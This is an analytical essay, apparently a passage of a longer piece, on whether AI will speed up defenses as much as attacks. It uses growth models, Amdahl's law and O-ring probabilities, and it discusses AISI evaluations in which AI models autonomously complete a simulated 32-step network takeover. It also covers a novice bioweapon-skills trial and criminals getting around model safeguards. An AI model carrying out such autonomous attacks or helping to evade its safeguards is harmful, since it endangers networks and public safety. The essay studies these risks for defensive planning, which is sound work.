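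Borge and colleagues also tested whether the Baumol effect explains the cost of military defense. In Norway between 1970 and 2012, defense prices rose 5.6 percent a year and private-sector prices 4.6 percent. At its peak, defense was 45 percent more expensive relative to private goods and services than in 1970. They estimate that each 1 percent rise in manufacturing productivity eventually raises the relative price of defense by 0.18 percent. Manufacturing productivity roughly quadrupled over the period, which accounts for nearly 70 percent of the increase in defense's relative price. A more divided parliament accounts for another 11 percent, perhaps because weak governments find it harder to control costs.

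The effect was weaker in defense than in the rest of the public sector, where prices rose by 5.9 percent a year. This fits the theory, because wages made up 40 percent of defense costs in 2010 but 62 percent of costs in public administration. When the same analysis was run as a check on restaurants and cafés, which also depend heavily on labor, manufacturing productivity raised prices there too, while parliament had no lasting effect.

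However, the test can't show whether defense itself became more productive. Norway's national accounts measure public services by their inputs, such as pay, equipment and supplies, and the price index tracks the prices of those inputs. If AI allowed one technician to protect as many networks as ten used to, the index would still record only the technician's pay. The result is good evidence that rising wages elsewhere push up military pay, but much weaker evidence about the cost of a given amount of protection.

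The figures also suggest that the Baumol effect is too slow to be decisive for a defense that a country needs within a few years. One percentage point a year adds up to about 5 percent in five years. Even if AI doubled manufacturing productivity, the Norwegian estimate implies that defense would become only about 14 percent more expensive relative to everything else. That assumes the relationship from 1970 to 2012 still holds, which is uncertain if AI changes wages in unfamiliar ways.

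### Why do weapons become more expensive?

Other military costs have risen faster than the Baumol effect can explain. A Norwegian report, *Materiellrelatert driftskostnadsvekst i Forsvaret*, found that the cost of operating military equipment rose about 3.75 percent a year above inflation between 1994 and 2002, after adjusting for how much the forces flew, sailed and trained. Norway's relative defense prices rose more slowly. Even if their whole 45 percent rise had happened after 1988, it would average only 1.6 percent a year.

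Competition between militaries is the most likely additional cause. *Defence investment cost escalation* explains that a military must at least match its adversary's weapons, which takes expensive technology. Its example is the step from the F-16 fighter jet to the F-22. *Investment cost escalation* (Hove and Lillekvelland, 2016) reports that earlier research identified this competition as the main reason each generation of weapons costs more than the last. Military equipment also has few suppliers and few buyers, so bargaining power affects its price.

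In *On Growing Operating Costs in the Armed Forces*, Hove and Lillekvelland (2019) found that the fixed costs of running the armed forces rose no faster than general inflation, while variable costs per unit of activity rose significantly. This counts against a simple Baumol story. They list slow productivity growth as one possible reason for the rise in variable costs, alongside complex technology and a shrinking number of units.

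Input costs for US naval ships have outpaced general prices by about as much as defense prices did in Norway. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Shipbuilding Composite Index and Its Rates of Change* reports that an index of these costs grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster than economy-wide prices between 1980 and 2022. The ships have also become more elaborate. A study by the research organization RAND, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *Why Are US Shipbuilding Costs Rising?*, separates the causes of rising costs that are outside the Navy's control from the features the Navy asks for.

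This distinction matters for AI-accelerated defense because cheap design could either lower or raise the cost of a ship. An engineer with AI tools could find a simpler ship that does the same job, or the Navy could ask for more features because designing them costs little. A flood barrier has no adversary to keep up with, so its cost depends more on wages and materials.

### Competition with the AI boom

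Data centers need electricians, construction crews and electrical transformers. Defenders need the same things to give a hospital backup power, protect a water plant or rebuild a damaged grid. This competition differs from the Baumol effect because it would push up prices even if productivity stayed the same everywhere.

Recent figures on defense labor come mainly from shipbuilding, which also employs electricians and other skilled trades. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Congress, the Golden Fleet, and the Shipbuilding Industrial Base in 2026* (2026) reports that employment in ship and boat building has not grown since 1990, although the Navy's 2025 plan would place more demand on shipyards than they have faced in the past decade. In April, Labs (2026), an analyst at the same office, told Congress that the Navy had budgeted more than $10 billion to cover cost growth on ships that Congress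 had already fully funded. He listed workforce problems and post-pandemic inflation among the causes of rising ship prices.

In a February 2026 article from NTSA, an association for the training and simulation industry, an interviewee said that defense companies have a similar shortage of skilled technical workers and have to pay more for them than other industrial companies do.

These sources document a shortage, but none measures how much of it the AI boom caused. Shipyard employment was flat for decades before the boom, so the boom can't be the original cause. It may still make the shortage worse by offering electricians other work, though this is an inference from both industries hiring them.

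The effect on transformers depends on how quickly factories expand. Suppose a country's factories make 100 large transformers a year and sell 80 to power companies and 20 to data centers. If data centers start ordering 60 a year and the factories don't expand, total orders rise to 140 and the backlog grows by 40 a year. After two years, a power company placing an order waits almost ten months longer.

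A power company would probably wait even longer for a transformer if the factories sold to the highest bidder. A transformer is a small part of a data center's cost, but the data center can't operate without one, so its owner would pay a large premium to avoid a delay. But a power company usually has to justify its spending to a regulator.

The boom could also help defenders later. Transformer factories built for data centers can sell to power companies too, and an apprentice who learns to wire a data center can later wire hospitals. But training takes four or five years, so an apprentice who started in 2026 would qualify in 2030 or 2031.

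## Do attackers have slow steps too?

A slow defense can still arrive in time, because attackers also have work to do before they can cause harm. Suppose a defense takes 30 months, as the hospital air disinfector did before AI, and an attack takes 36 months to prepare. If both sides start together, the defense is ready six months early. Now suppose AI does all the analysis and design for both sides, which cuts the defense to 18 months. If it cuts the attack to 12 months, the defense arrives six months late, even though it takes 12 months less than before.

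In Amdahl's terms, each side needs T × (1 − p) after AI, where T is its original time and p is the share of that time that AI removes. In the example, p is 40 percent for the defender and 67 percent for the attacker. AI proportionally speeds up the side whose work contains the larger share of thinking more. Comparing the two sides therefore requires knowing what holds up attackers, as well as knowing that tests and approvals hold up defenders.

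Attackers and defenders also rarely start at the same time. Researchers who find a software flaw first can fix it before attackers know it exists, while a new pathogen has usually spread before anyone begins work on a vaccine.

### One broken link

Jones thinks that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. In a podcast interview published by McDowell (2026), he imagines a chain of 20 links. If AI makes 17 of them infinitely strong, the other three still limit the chain. But an attacker needs to break only one link to make the whole chain useless. Jones worries about attacks on the electricity grid and the financial system.

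Jones says his simulations made him optimistic at first because they seemed to give people 20 or 30 years to adapt. He is now probably more worried than he was a year ago, partly because of Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic used to find software flaws.

The CES formula behind his growth model quantifies this asymmetry. The table shows how total output changes with the output of a single task that accounts for 2 percent of all costs, which is roughly software's share.

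| Change in the task's output | Total output at σ = 0.3 | Total output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes infinite | +0.9% | +2% |
| Falls by half | −3.3% | −2% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% | −15% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited software would add less than 1 percent to output, while losing nine tenths of existing software would cut output in half. Sabotage could therefore be very damaging in this model, even though AI's benefits are modest.

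These figures overstate what most attacks could do. The formula treats all software as a single task, so an attacker would have to disable nearly everyone's software at once to cause the loss in the bottom row. If one bank's computers go down, the other banks carry on. A 51 percent loss that lasts only a week also reduces the year's output by just about 1 percent. But σ may be even lower during an outage than in the multi-year data economists use to estimate it, because firms have no time to find substitutes.

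Jones's argument is about the damage after a link breaks. It doesn't cover how hard a link is to break, which depends on the attacker's own chain of steps.

### An attack is also a chain

Sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a Center for a New American Security report. Cyberattacks played a fairly modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive to play a decisive part. Withers thinks this shows how the pace of human work limits attackers, and that capable enough AI could remove that limit.

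Kremer's O-ring model shows how much a long chain of steps protects defenders. In the model, making a product takes many tasks, and the product's expected value depends on the probabilities of completing each task properly, multiplied together. Likewise, if an attack has 32 steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^32.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all 32 succeed | Average attempts per success |
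|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | about 1,260 |
| 90% | 3% | 29 |
| 95% | 19% | 5 |
| 97% | 38% | 3 |
| 98% | 52% | 2 |
| 99% | 72% | 1.4 |

An attacker with a 90 percent success rate at each step of a long attack almost always fails. This protection can shrink quickly, because raising the rate to 97 percent makes the whole attack 11 times as likely to succeed. Tests of individual steps would show only a small improvement.

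The formula assumes that a single failure ends the attack. If the attacker can try each step a second time, and the two tries are independent, a 90 percent chance of success per step becomes 99 percent. The whole attack then succeeds 72 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. Defenders can prevent the second try if they notice the first. If defenders have a 5 percent chance of catching the attack at each step, even an attacker who makes no mistakes completes all 32 steps only 19 percent of the time.

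Attackers can also repeat the whole attempt. In the interview, Jones considers a terrorist who asks an AI system to design a deadly virus. He answers the objection that most of the designs would fail by saying that the AI could produce a hundred. If each had a 1 percent chance of working, independently of the others, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one worked. But if all the designs depend on the same person's poor laboratory skills, they will tend to fail together. Extra designs would then help the attacker as little as they help a country with a single test chamber.

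### A laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on whether AI removes this laboratory bottleneck comes from a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model the skills for producing a virus. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

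Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the rate without it or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an AI effect that doubled the odds of success. The trial rules out a very large benefit for novices with mid-2025 models, but not a moderate one.

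Other measures leaned toward AI. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. In an analysis added afterward, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

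AI users got further but still rarely finished, as one would expect from a chain with a few very hard steps. If one late step succeeds only one time in ten, improving every earlier step cannot raise the overall success rate above 10 percent. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual technique more easily by watching someone do it.

The trial left out some of a real attacker's slow work. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and materials and let participants complete the tasks separately, whereas a real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and connect the steps. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong. A trained biologist with bad intentions might get more out of the same model.

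The models have also improved. Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. There seems to be no similar published trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how much of this bottleneck remains.

### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyberattacks take no manual skill, and AI has improved at them very quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, which an attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over fully. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best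 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

Under the O-ring formula, an overall success rate of 3 in 10 corresponds to 96.3 percent at each step, and 6 in 10 corresponds to 98.4 percent. Improving each step by about two percentage points was enough to double the overall success rate.

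But the real steps are not equally hard. If they were, the earlier version would have completed about 18 steps on average instead of 22, and its seven failed attempts would have stopped after about 12 steps instead of about 18. A few difficult steps probably stopped most of the attempts. A model that learns to get past one of them can improve suddenly, so a forecast based on its average skill could miss the change.

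For the same reason, the number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to its difficulty. AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, is an attack on an industrial control system with only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version never did, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so its failure showed little about industrial equipment.

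Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by this much about 18 percent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the newer version also did better on Cooling Tower, and the trend has continued. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the 32-step attack.

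The simulation is much easier than a well-defended network. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI also gives the model access to the network at the start, so the test leaves out the work of breaking in. If real defenders had a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, the newer version's success rate would fall from 60 percent to about 12 percent.

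AISI's limits on computing power have the opposite effect. Models were still improving at the largest budget it tested, so an attacker who spent more would probably do better.

AISI also measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At the February rate, the length would more than triple in the eight months that the hypothetical power plant needed to find one flaw, patch it and update its systems. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is not a forecast.

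### What attackers can leave out

Attackers save time mainly because they skip steps that protect other people:

- They don't need approval. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine waited about a month for emergency authorization after the first result of its large trial.
- They don't need to test for safety. The NotPetya malware of 2017 first hit Ukrainian businesses and then spread around the world, causing more than $10 billion in damage. A defender who released an update with such side effects would face lawsuits.
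- They don't need universal coverage. It took another four months to open vaccination to every American adult, while a criminal who wants a ransom needs only one company that hasn't installed a patch.

Withers adds that attackers can tolerate failures in their AI systems more easily than defenders can. For example, a model that breaks half the computers it is used on may still be useful to an attacker who wants to damage them.

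He also expects the cost of running AI to favor attackers. If a thorough AI search for weaknesses costs $1,000 per system, a company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search 10 of them for $10,000. The defenders' disadvantage shrinks when many organizations run the same software, because one search and one patch can serve all of them. It remains for software a company wrote itself and for mistakes in its network setup.

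Attackers have burdens too. They usually have to work in secret, which makes it hard to recruit people or buy equipment openly, and they may have to get past several defenses in a row. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors defenders and nine that it favors attackers. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others, and that no single answer applies to the whole field.

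### The race after a patch

When a developer publishes a patch, attackers can start studying it to find the flaw, and users can start installing it. Because both sides start at the same moment, this is the easiest part of the race to measure.

Attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch's release and the first exploitation of the flaw it fixes fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. VulnCheck found that, of the flaws first known to be exploited in 2025, about 29 percent were exploited on or before the day they became public, up from about 24 percent in 2024. Installing patches faster would not protect users in those cases, because the attack comes before the patch or on the same day.

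Both sets of figures end before the release of Mythos Preview, which can build such attacks within hours. They also count only flaws that someone exploited. Attackers are known to have used only a tiny share of published flaws, so most patches don't involve a race with attackers, but defenders can't be sure in advance which ones will.

AI can help attackers in this race without helping defenders. In the power plant example, the patch becomes public after six weeks, and the plant installs it six and a half months later, after the equipment maker has passed it on and the yearly shutdown has begun. If an attacker needs a month to build an attack from the patch, the plant is exposed for five and a half months. If AI cuts that month to a few hours, the plant is exposed for nearly the whole six and a half. AI that finds and patches the flaw instantly saves the defenders six weeks, but those weeks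 come before the patch is public, so the plant is exposed for just as long unless it also installs the patch faster.

Defenders can gain time before publication if they get the best models first, as Anthropic intended with Project Glasswing. How long this head start lasts depends partly on how soon attackers can use a comparable open model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. According to The Decoder, open models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on AISI's 32-step attack. On shorter tasks, the gap is about four months, down from 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 evaluations.

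These gaps may not hold for the newest models. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The head start also doesn't protect against a government with an equally good model or a criminal who gets around a closed model's safeguards.

Suppose the gap is seven months, and the power plant has a flaw that attackers could find only with a model as good as the newest one. Without AI, the plant needs eight months to find, patch and update, so it finishes a month too late. If AI makes finding and patching instant, the plant needs six and a half months and finishes two weeks early. If it also schedules two evenly spaced shutdowns a year instead of one, it finishes after three and a half months, halfway through the gap.

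## Which parts of the growth argument hold for defense, and which do not?

The power plant in the last example either updates its systems before attackers can find the flaw or fails to, by a margin of a few weeks. Growth models instead estimate things like how much richer a country will be in 2060. Their premises suit whole economies, and only some of those premises fit a single defense.

The table lists premises that the named economists state or build into their models. The verdicts in the last column are inferences, because Jones and Tonetti model economies and industries, not defense programs.

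| Premise | Who relies on it | Does it carry over to defense? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total limited | Jones and Tonetti | Yes for the steps of building one defense, but not for several defenses that back each other up |
| Output over decades is what counts | Jones and Tonetti | No, a defense needs a date or a probability of harm |
| Workers and machines move to the scarce task | Jones and Tonetti | Partly, because money can't buy some of the days |
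| One elasticity, about 0.3, describes how tasks combine | Jones and Tonetti | There is little evidence for any single program |
| Customers use a slow service while someone performs it | Baumol, in his quartet example | Often not, because people can store many defenses |
| Buyers pay more for whatever is scarce | Baumol, Jones and Tonetti | Often not, because everyone shares the protection and few pay for it |

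### The limit on what free analysis can gain

The first premise is the best supported. Amdahl's law limits how much faster people can build a single defense. Instant design would have shortened the Moderna vaccine's 343-day timeline by three days, and finding software flaws faster has mostly lengthened the queue of flaws waiting for patches.

Software projects had the same limit long before AI. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gives a rule of thumb for schedules: a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing the components and a quarter for testing the whole system. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would finish 1.2 times as fast. If it also did the planning instantly, the project would finish twice as fast. Brooks found that few projects scheduled half their time for testing,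 but most spent that much.

The limit applies to a fixed list of steps. Jones and Tonetti also use a fixed list, made up of tasks people have always done, such as tilling the soil. They treat an invention as a new way to do an old task, such as tilling with an ox-drawn plow and later with a tractor.

A defender can sometimes drop steps altogether. The firewall rules against the Linux flaw could protect servers that were still waiting for a patch. Suppose an instant AI analysis shows that an air filter regulators have already approved would protect the hospital wards as well as a new device. Design, testing and approval then disappear from the 30-month schedule. That leaves one month to notice the need, three to manufacture the filters, three to install them and one to train the staff. The wards have protection after eight months, a speedup of 3.75 instead of 1.67. Amdahl's limit for one design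 can therefore badly underestimate the speedup from analysis that helps people choose what to build.

### A date instead of a growth rate

Jones and Tonetti study periods of a decade or longer and run their simulations to 2075. A one-year delay hardly shows on that scale, but it can determine whether a vaccine arrives before an epidemic peaks.

For a defense, the more useful quantity is the chance that harm comes before the protection does. Suppose the hospital device protects against an outbreak with a constant risk of about 4 percent a year. In a second case, the risk starts there but doubles every year, perhaps because AI makes pathogens easier to design.

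| Yearly risk of the outbreak | Chance it comes before a device that takes 30 months | Chance it comes before a device that takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 4% | 9.5% | 5.8% |
| Starts at 4% and doubles every year | 24% | 10% |

AI saves 12 months in both rows, but this reduces risk by about 4 percentage points in the first and 14 in the second. We can't infer the reduction in risk from the speedup alone.

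Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a designer of US nuclear weapons, make a related argument in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They write that military planners have relied on defenses developing in step with the science available to adversaries. Defenses develop slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should end in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

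They expect AI to speed up only the science clock. They calculate that, at the pace of progress before AI, predictions of protein structure would have reached AlphaFold's accuracy in the 2070s. They also cite faster weather simulation and the discovery of stable materials. All three examples involve prediction or calculation, and none shows an adversary completing a weapon sooner. These examples support the premise that analysis is becoming cheap better than they support the conclusion that threats will arrive early.

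### Can extra people buy days?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms can reassign a given stock of workers and machines to any task, so workers freed by automation move to tasks where workers are scarce. But on a project's critical path, extra workers help only if they can divide the slow step among themselves.

Brooks contrasts reaping wheat, which many people can do side by side, with bearing a child, which takes nine months no matter how many women help. Most projects lie between the two, because workers who share a task have to coordinate. If every pair must coordinate separately, 3 people form 3 pairs, 10 people form 45 and 50 people form 1,225.

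Brooks's best-known example is a job of 12 person-months that three people should finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months remain, and the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress. At the end of that month, seven person-months remain for a team of five. Brooks concludes that the project will be about as late as if nobody had joined. He states his law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

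The training alone doesn't make the project later. Five people would finish the remaining seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so the project would end after 4.4 months, whereas the original three people would have needed five months. Brooks reaches his conclusion by counting the extra work of dividing the job again and testing the result, but he doesn't quantify that work. It would have to take three person-months to cancel the gain, and more to delay the project.

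Brooks called his law an outrageous oversimplification when he stated it. He later cited research that found that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always delay it further, and that adding them early is much safer. He still kept the law as a rough guide.

Barry Boehm's data on 63 software projects, most of them in aerospace, give a numerical version. Anderson (2000), in *20th Anniversary Reflections*, lecture notes on Brooks's book, reports Boehm's formula for the most economical schedule:

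months = 2.5 × (person-months of work)^(1/3)

Boehm's formula predicts that a project of 1,000 person-months will take 25 months. Hardly any projects finished in less than three quarters of the predicted time, which is about 19 months here, no matter how many people worked on them. The formula also implies that a project with an eighth of the work takes half as long, so if AI did seven eighths of the work and the formula still applied, the schedule would fall from 25 months to 12.5. But Boehm's data describe human teams before 1981, so this only illustrates how weakly time can depend on effort.

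Newer data don't settle how team size affects productivity. Earlier studies with similar methods disagreed, and some found that productivity rises with team size, so Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues assembled a large collection of GitHub projects for *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022). *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), which examines why such conclusions are unstable, reports that the models by Gote and colleagues consistently showed people in larger teams producing less each.

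That is weaker than Brooks's law. If a team grows from five people to ten and each person gets 20 percent less done, the team still does 60 percent more. The data also compare teams of different sizes, while the law is about adding people to a late project.

For defense, whether the work is one large project or many small ones matters more than the exact size of the effect. The thousands of unpatched open-source flaws are mostly separate jobs in different programs, so extra engineers could work on them in parallel after some training. A new control system for a power grid is one connected job, so Brooks's warning applies to it more directly. Neither kind of project has a fixed waiting period like the time a vaccine trial needs for immunity to develop.

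AI labor might avoid some of the overhead Brooks described. A manager could copy an AI system that already knows the project, so each new worker wouldn't need a month of a colleague's time. The copies would still have to coordinate and wait for any test that must run in real time.

### Industry averages and single programs

Jones and Tonetti take their σ of 0.3 from studies of how easily machines replace labor. Their own accounts cover agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail, software, and private business as a whole. Private business excludes government agencies, which do much of the testing, approving and buying for defense.

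An industry can also substitute machines for workers in ways that a single program can't. Some car factories use many robots and others use few. When wages rise, costs increase most at the factories with few robots, and they lose customers to the others. The industry then uses more machines per worker, even though no factory has changed its methods. A program to build one vaccine can't shift work between projects this way, though a government that funds ten vaccine programs has some of that flexibility.

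The growth formula's result depends heavily on the elasticity σ, which is uncertain. For the hospital device, the formula gives a speedup of 1.24 at σ = 0.3 but 3.3 at σ = 0.7, the highest estimate that Jones and Tonetti cite. The device's schedule gives 1.67 without an estimate of σ. For a single program, a list of steps and their durations is better evidence than any industry average.

### Does one perfect part help?

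In the growth models, each task depends on the others, so perfecting one raises output only a little. Whether the same is true of a country's defenses depends on how they combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways people's contributions to a public good can combine. A public good benefits everyone, including those who don't pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's.

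The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the distinction to computer systems and illustrates it with a city under attack:

- Summation: the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the total work of all the builders.
- Weakest link: the wall varies in height, and the attackers come over at the lowest point.
- Best shot: the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

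Cornes and Hartley (2006) model such combinations with a generalized form of the CES function, the formula behind the growth models. The function raises each contribution to an exponent, which is (σ−1)/σ in the growth models. A very negative exponent gives the weakest-link case, an exponent of 1 gives the sum, and a very large positive exponent gives the best-shot case. Since σ is positive in a growth model, the exponent cannot exceed 1, so no choice of σ can represent a defense in which one success is enough.

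The search for a design is often a best-shot problem, in which one success is enough and the failures hardly matter. Generous and colleagues consider challenges whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding an algorithm that breaks a code. They estimate that a team of six experts might spend a million dollars to produce one promising long shot, while AI systems could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. This advantage shrinks when solutions are harder to check. The final check on a vaccine design is a trial with thousands of people, so nobody can test a thousand designs that way.

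Defenses already in use can also back each other up. If an attack has to get past three independent layers that each stop half of all attempts, 12.5 percent of attempts get through (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the same three barriers instead guard three separate entrances, the attacker can choose an entrance and face only one barrier, so 50 percent get through.

| Improvement | Attacks that get through three layers | Attacks that get through the weakest of three entrances |
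|---|---|---|
| None: each barrier stops half | 12.5% | 50% |
| One barrier stops 90% | 2.5% | 50% |
| One barrier is perfect | 0% | 50% |
| Two barriers are perfect | 0% | 50% |
| All three are perfect | 0% | 0% |

One perfect layer makes the other two unnecessary, which is the opposite of what happens in a growth model. Perfecting one or even two of the entrances changes nothing if attackers know which entrance is weakest. If they choose at random, one perfect entrance cuts the share of attacks that succeed from 50 percent to 33 percent.

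The arrangement also affects when people are safe. Suppose three barriers take 8, 18 and 30 months to build, and each works perfectly once built. People are fully protected after 8 months if the barriers are layers, but only after 30 months if each guards a separate entrance.

Amdahl's law still determines how soon each barrier is ready, because each needs its own design, testing and installation. But defenders who can choose among layers can start with the one that has the fewest slow steps, a choice that defenders of entrances don't have.

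Attackers and defenders also respond to each other's spending. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, model a contest in which whoever commits more force to a target wins it. A defender of layers needs to hold only one target, while a defender of entrances must hold them all. If there are three targets and both sides value the outcome equally, their formulas give opposite results for the two arrangements:

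| | Three layers | Three entrances |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's expected gain, after costs | two thirds of the prize | nothing |
| Attacker's expected gain, after costs | nothing | two thirds of the prize |
| Side that sometimes gives up | the attacker, two thirds of the time | the defender, two thirds of the time |

The layers help the defender more than the percentages suggest, because they also discourage attacks. Attackers who target an entrance pick only one, whereas those who attack layers must commit force to all three. The model leaves out luck by assuming that the side with more force always wins, so its exact fractions don't describe real conflicts.

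Varian's model of a single defender and a single attacker has a sharp threshold. If effort costs the defender less per dollar at stake than it costs the attacker, the attacker gives up. If it costs the defender more, the defender has to make its maximum effort. Suppose effort costs the defender 10 cents, and the attacker 40 cents, per dollar at stake. If AI halves the defender's cost and cuts the attacker's to a tenth, the figures become 5 and 4 cents, and the defender loses the advantage. A smooth growth curve has no such reversal, although real conflicts are probably less abrupt than the model.

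### When layers fail together

The 12.5 percent figure depends on layers failing independently, but in practice they often share a weakness. If a firewall, a server and a backup system all run Linux, one kernel flaw could defeat all three. Most Covid-19 vaccines trained the immune system on the spike protein, so a change in that protein could weaken all of them at once.

Suppose that each layer still stops half of all attacks, but some attacks exploit a shared weakness and defeat all three layers. The layers respond independently to the other attacks.

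| Attacks that exploit a shared weakness | Attacks that get through | Attacks that get through if one layer becomes perfect against all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 25% | 28% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a quarter of attacks exploit the shared weakness, perfecting one layer against the other attacks lowers the total by only about 3 percentage points. In the bottom row, three layers are no better than one. So the objection is right that the simple calculation exaggerates the value of layers, and the error can be very large. But layers still don't behave like entrances, because one layer that stops every attack, including those that exploit the shared weakness, is enough however badly the others fail.

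Attackers can deliberately make layers of defense more likely to fail together. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, an attacker who takes on a layered defense commits force to every layer, and in the solution they construct, more force against one layer comes with more force against the others. Testing one layer at a time with ordinary attacks would miss this and overestimate the protection.

### Defenses that people can store

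Defenders can do some work in quiet years and store the results for busy ones, as with vaccine doses, spare transformers and tested designs. Baumol's musicians can't store a live performance. The stored work often includes the slowest step. The approved air filter shortened the hospital's wait to eight months because someone had already done its testing and paperwork. If the hospital also had the filters in stock, it would save the three months of manufacture and wait only five.

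A bottleneck matters less when its output can be stored before an emergency. A country whose test chamber handles two devices a year can test 20 in ten quiet years. If an emergency in the eleventh year requires only one device, the chamber's speed during the emergency doesn't matter, as long as one of the 20 suits the threat.

A growth model measures output per year, but many defenses depend more on the accumulated stock. Building that stock still uses scarce testers, so the Baumol effect can raise its cost. The higher cost is less likely to cause a delay, though, because the stock can be built up over time.

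Stocks also expire. If a country keeps 20 million doses that last five years, it has to replace 4 million every year. Storage thus replaces one urgent job with a smaller permanent one, which becomes more expensive as wages rise.

Other stocks lose their value because the threat changes. Generous and colleagues note that Columbia-class submarines will serve until late in this century, so planners must guess what science will make possible over that time. Planning a flood barrier is easier because, although sea levels can rise, water doesn't adapt to the barrier's design.

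One of their remedies is to keep many different weapon options ready, including some that the US developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough defeats them all. This combines storage with layering, and they admit it could provoke an arms race.

Some protection can't be stored. Nurses have to treat people when they fall ill, and network staff have to watch for intruders during an attack. Baumol's argument fits these jobs well. As AI makes other parts of defense cheaper, these jobs may come to make up most of its cost, even if they don't determine when a new defense is ready.

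### Who pays for shared protection?

In the growth models, a scarce task becomes more valuable, so its price rises and workers move to it. This requires someone to pay the higher price, but individual buyers have little reason to pay for the full benefit of a public good. A bottleneck in defense can therefore be severe without raising anyone's wage. For example, the volunteers who maintain open-source software received no pay as their backlog grew.

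Varian's model shows how large the shortfall can be. Suppose ten hospitals share a network, and each would lose $10 million if it failed. Every $1 million of effort cuts the chance of failure to 37 percent of what it was. First suppose that reliability depends on the hospitals' total effort. A hospital acting alone stops paying when the chance of failure reaches 10 percent, because another dollar would then reduce its own expected loss by less than a dollar. The other nine then have no reason to add anything. If the ten decided together, they would count all $100 million of possible losses and continue until the chance was 1 percent.

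If reliability depends on the least careful hospital and all ten have the same losses, a hospital that skimps endangers itself as much as the others, so each matches the rest. At best they reach a 10 percent chance of failure, the same level they would choose together, because any further improvement would require all ten to pay.

Problems arise when the participants differ. If one of the ten would lose only $2 million, it stops adding effort once the chance of failure falls to 50 percent, and extra effort by the other nine achieves nothing. If the ten decided together, they would choose a chance of failure of about 11 percent. Varian finds that systems of this kind become less reliable as the number of participants grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very expensive, while systems that depend on total effort become more reliable.

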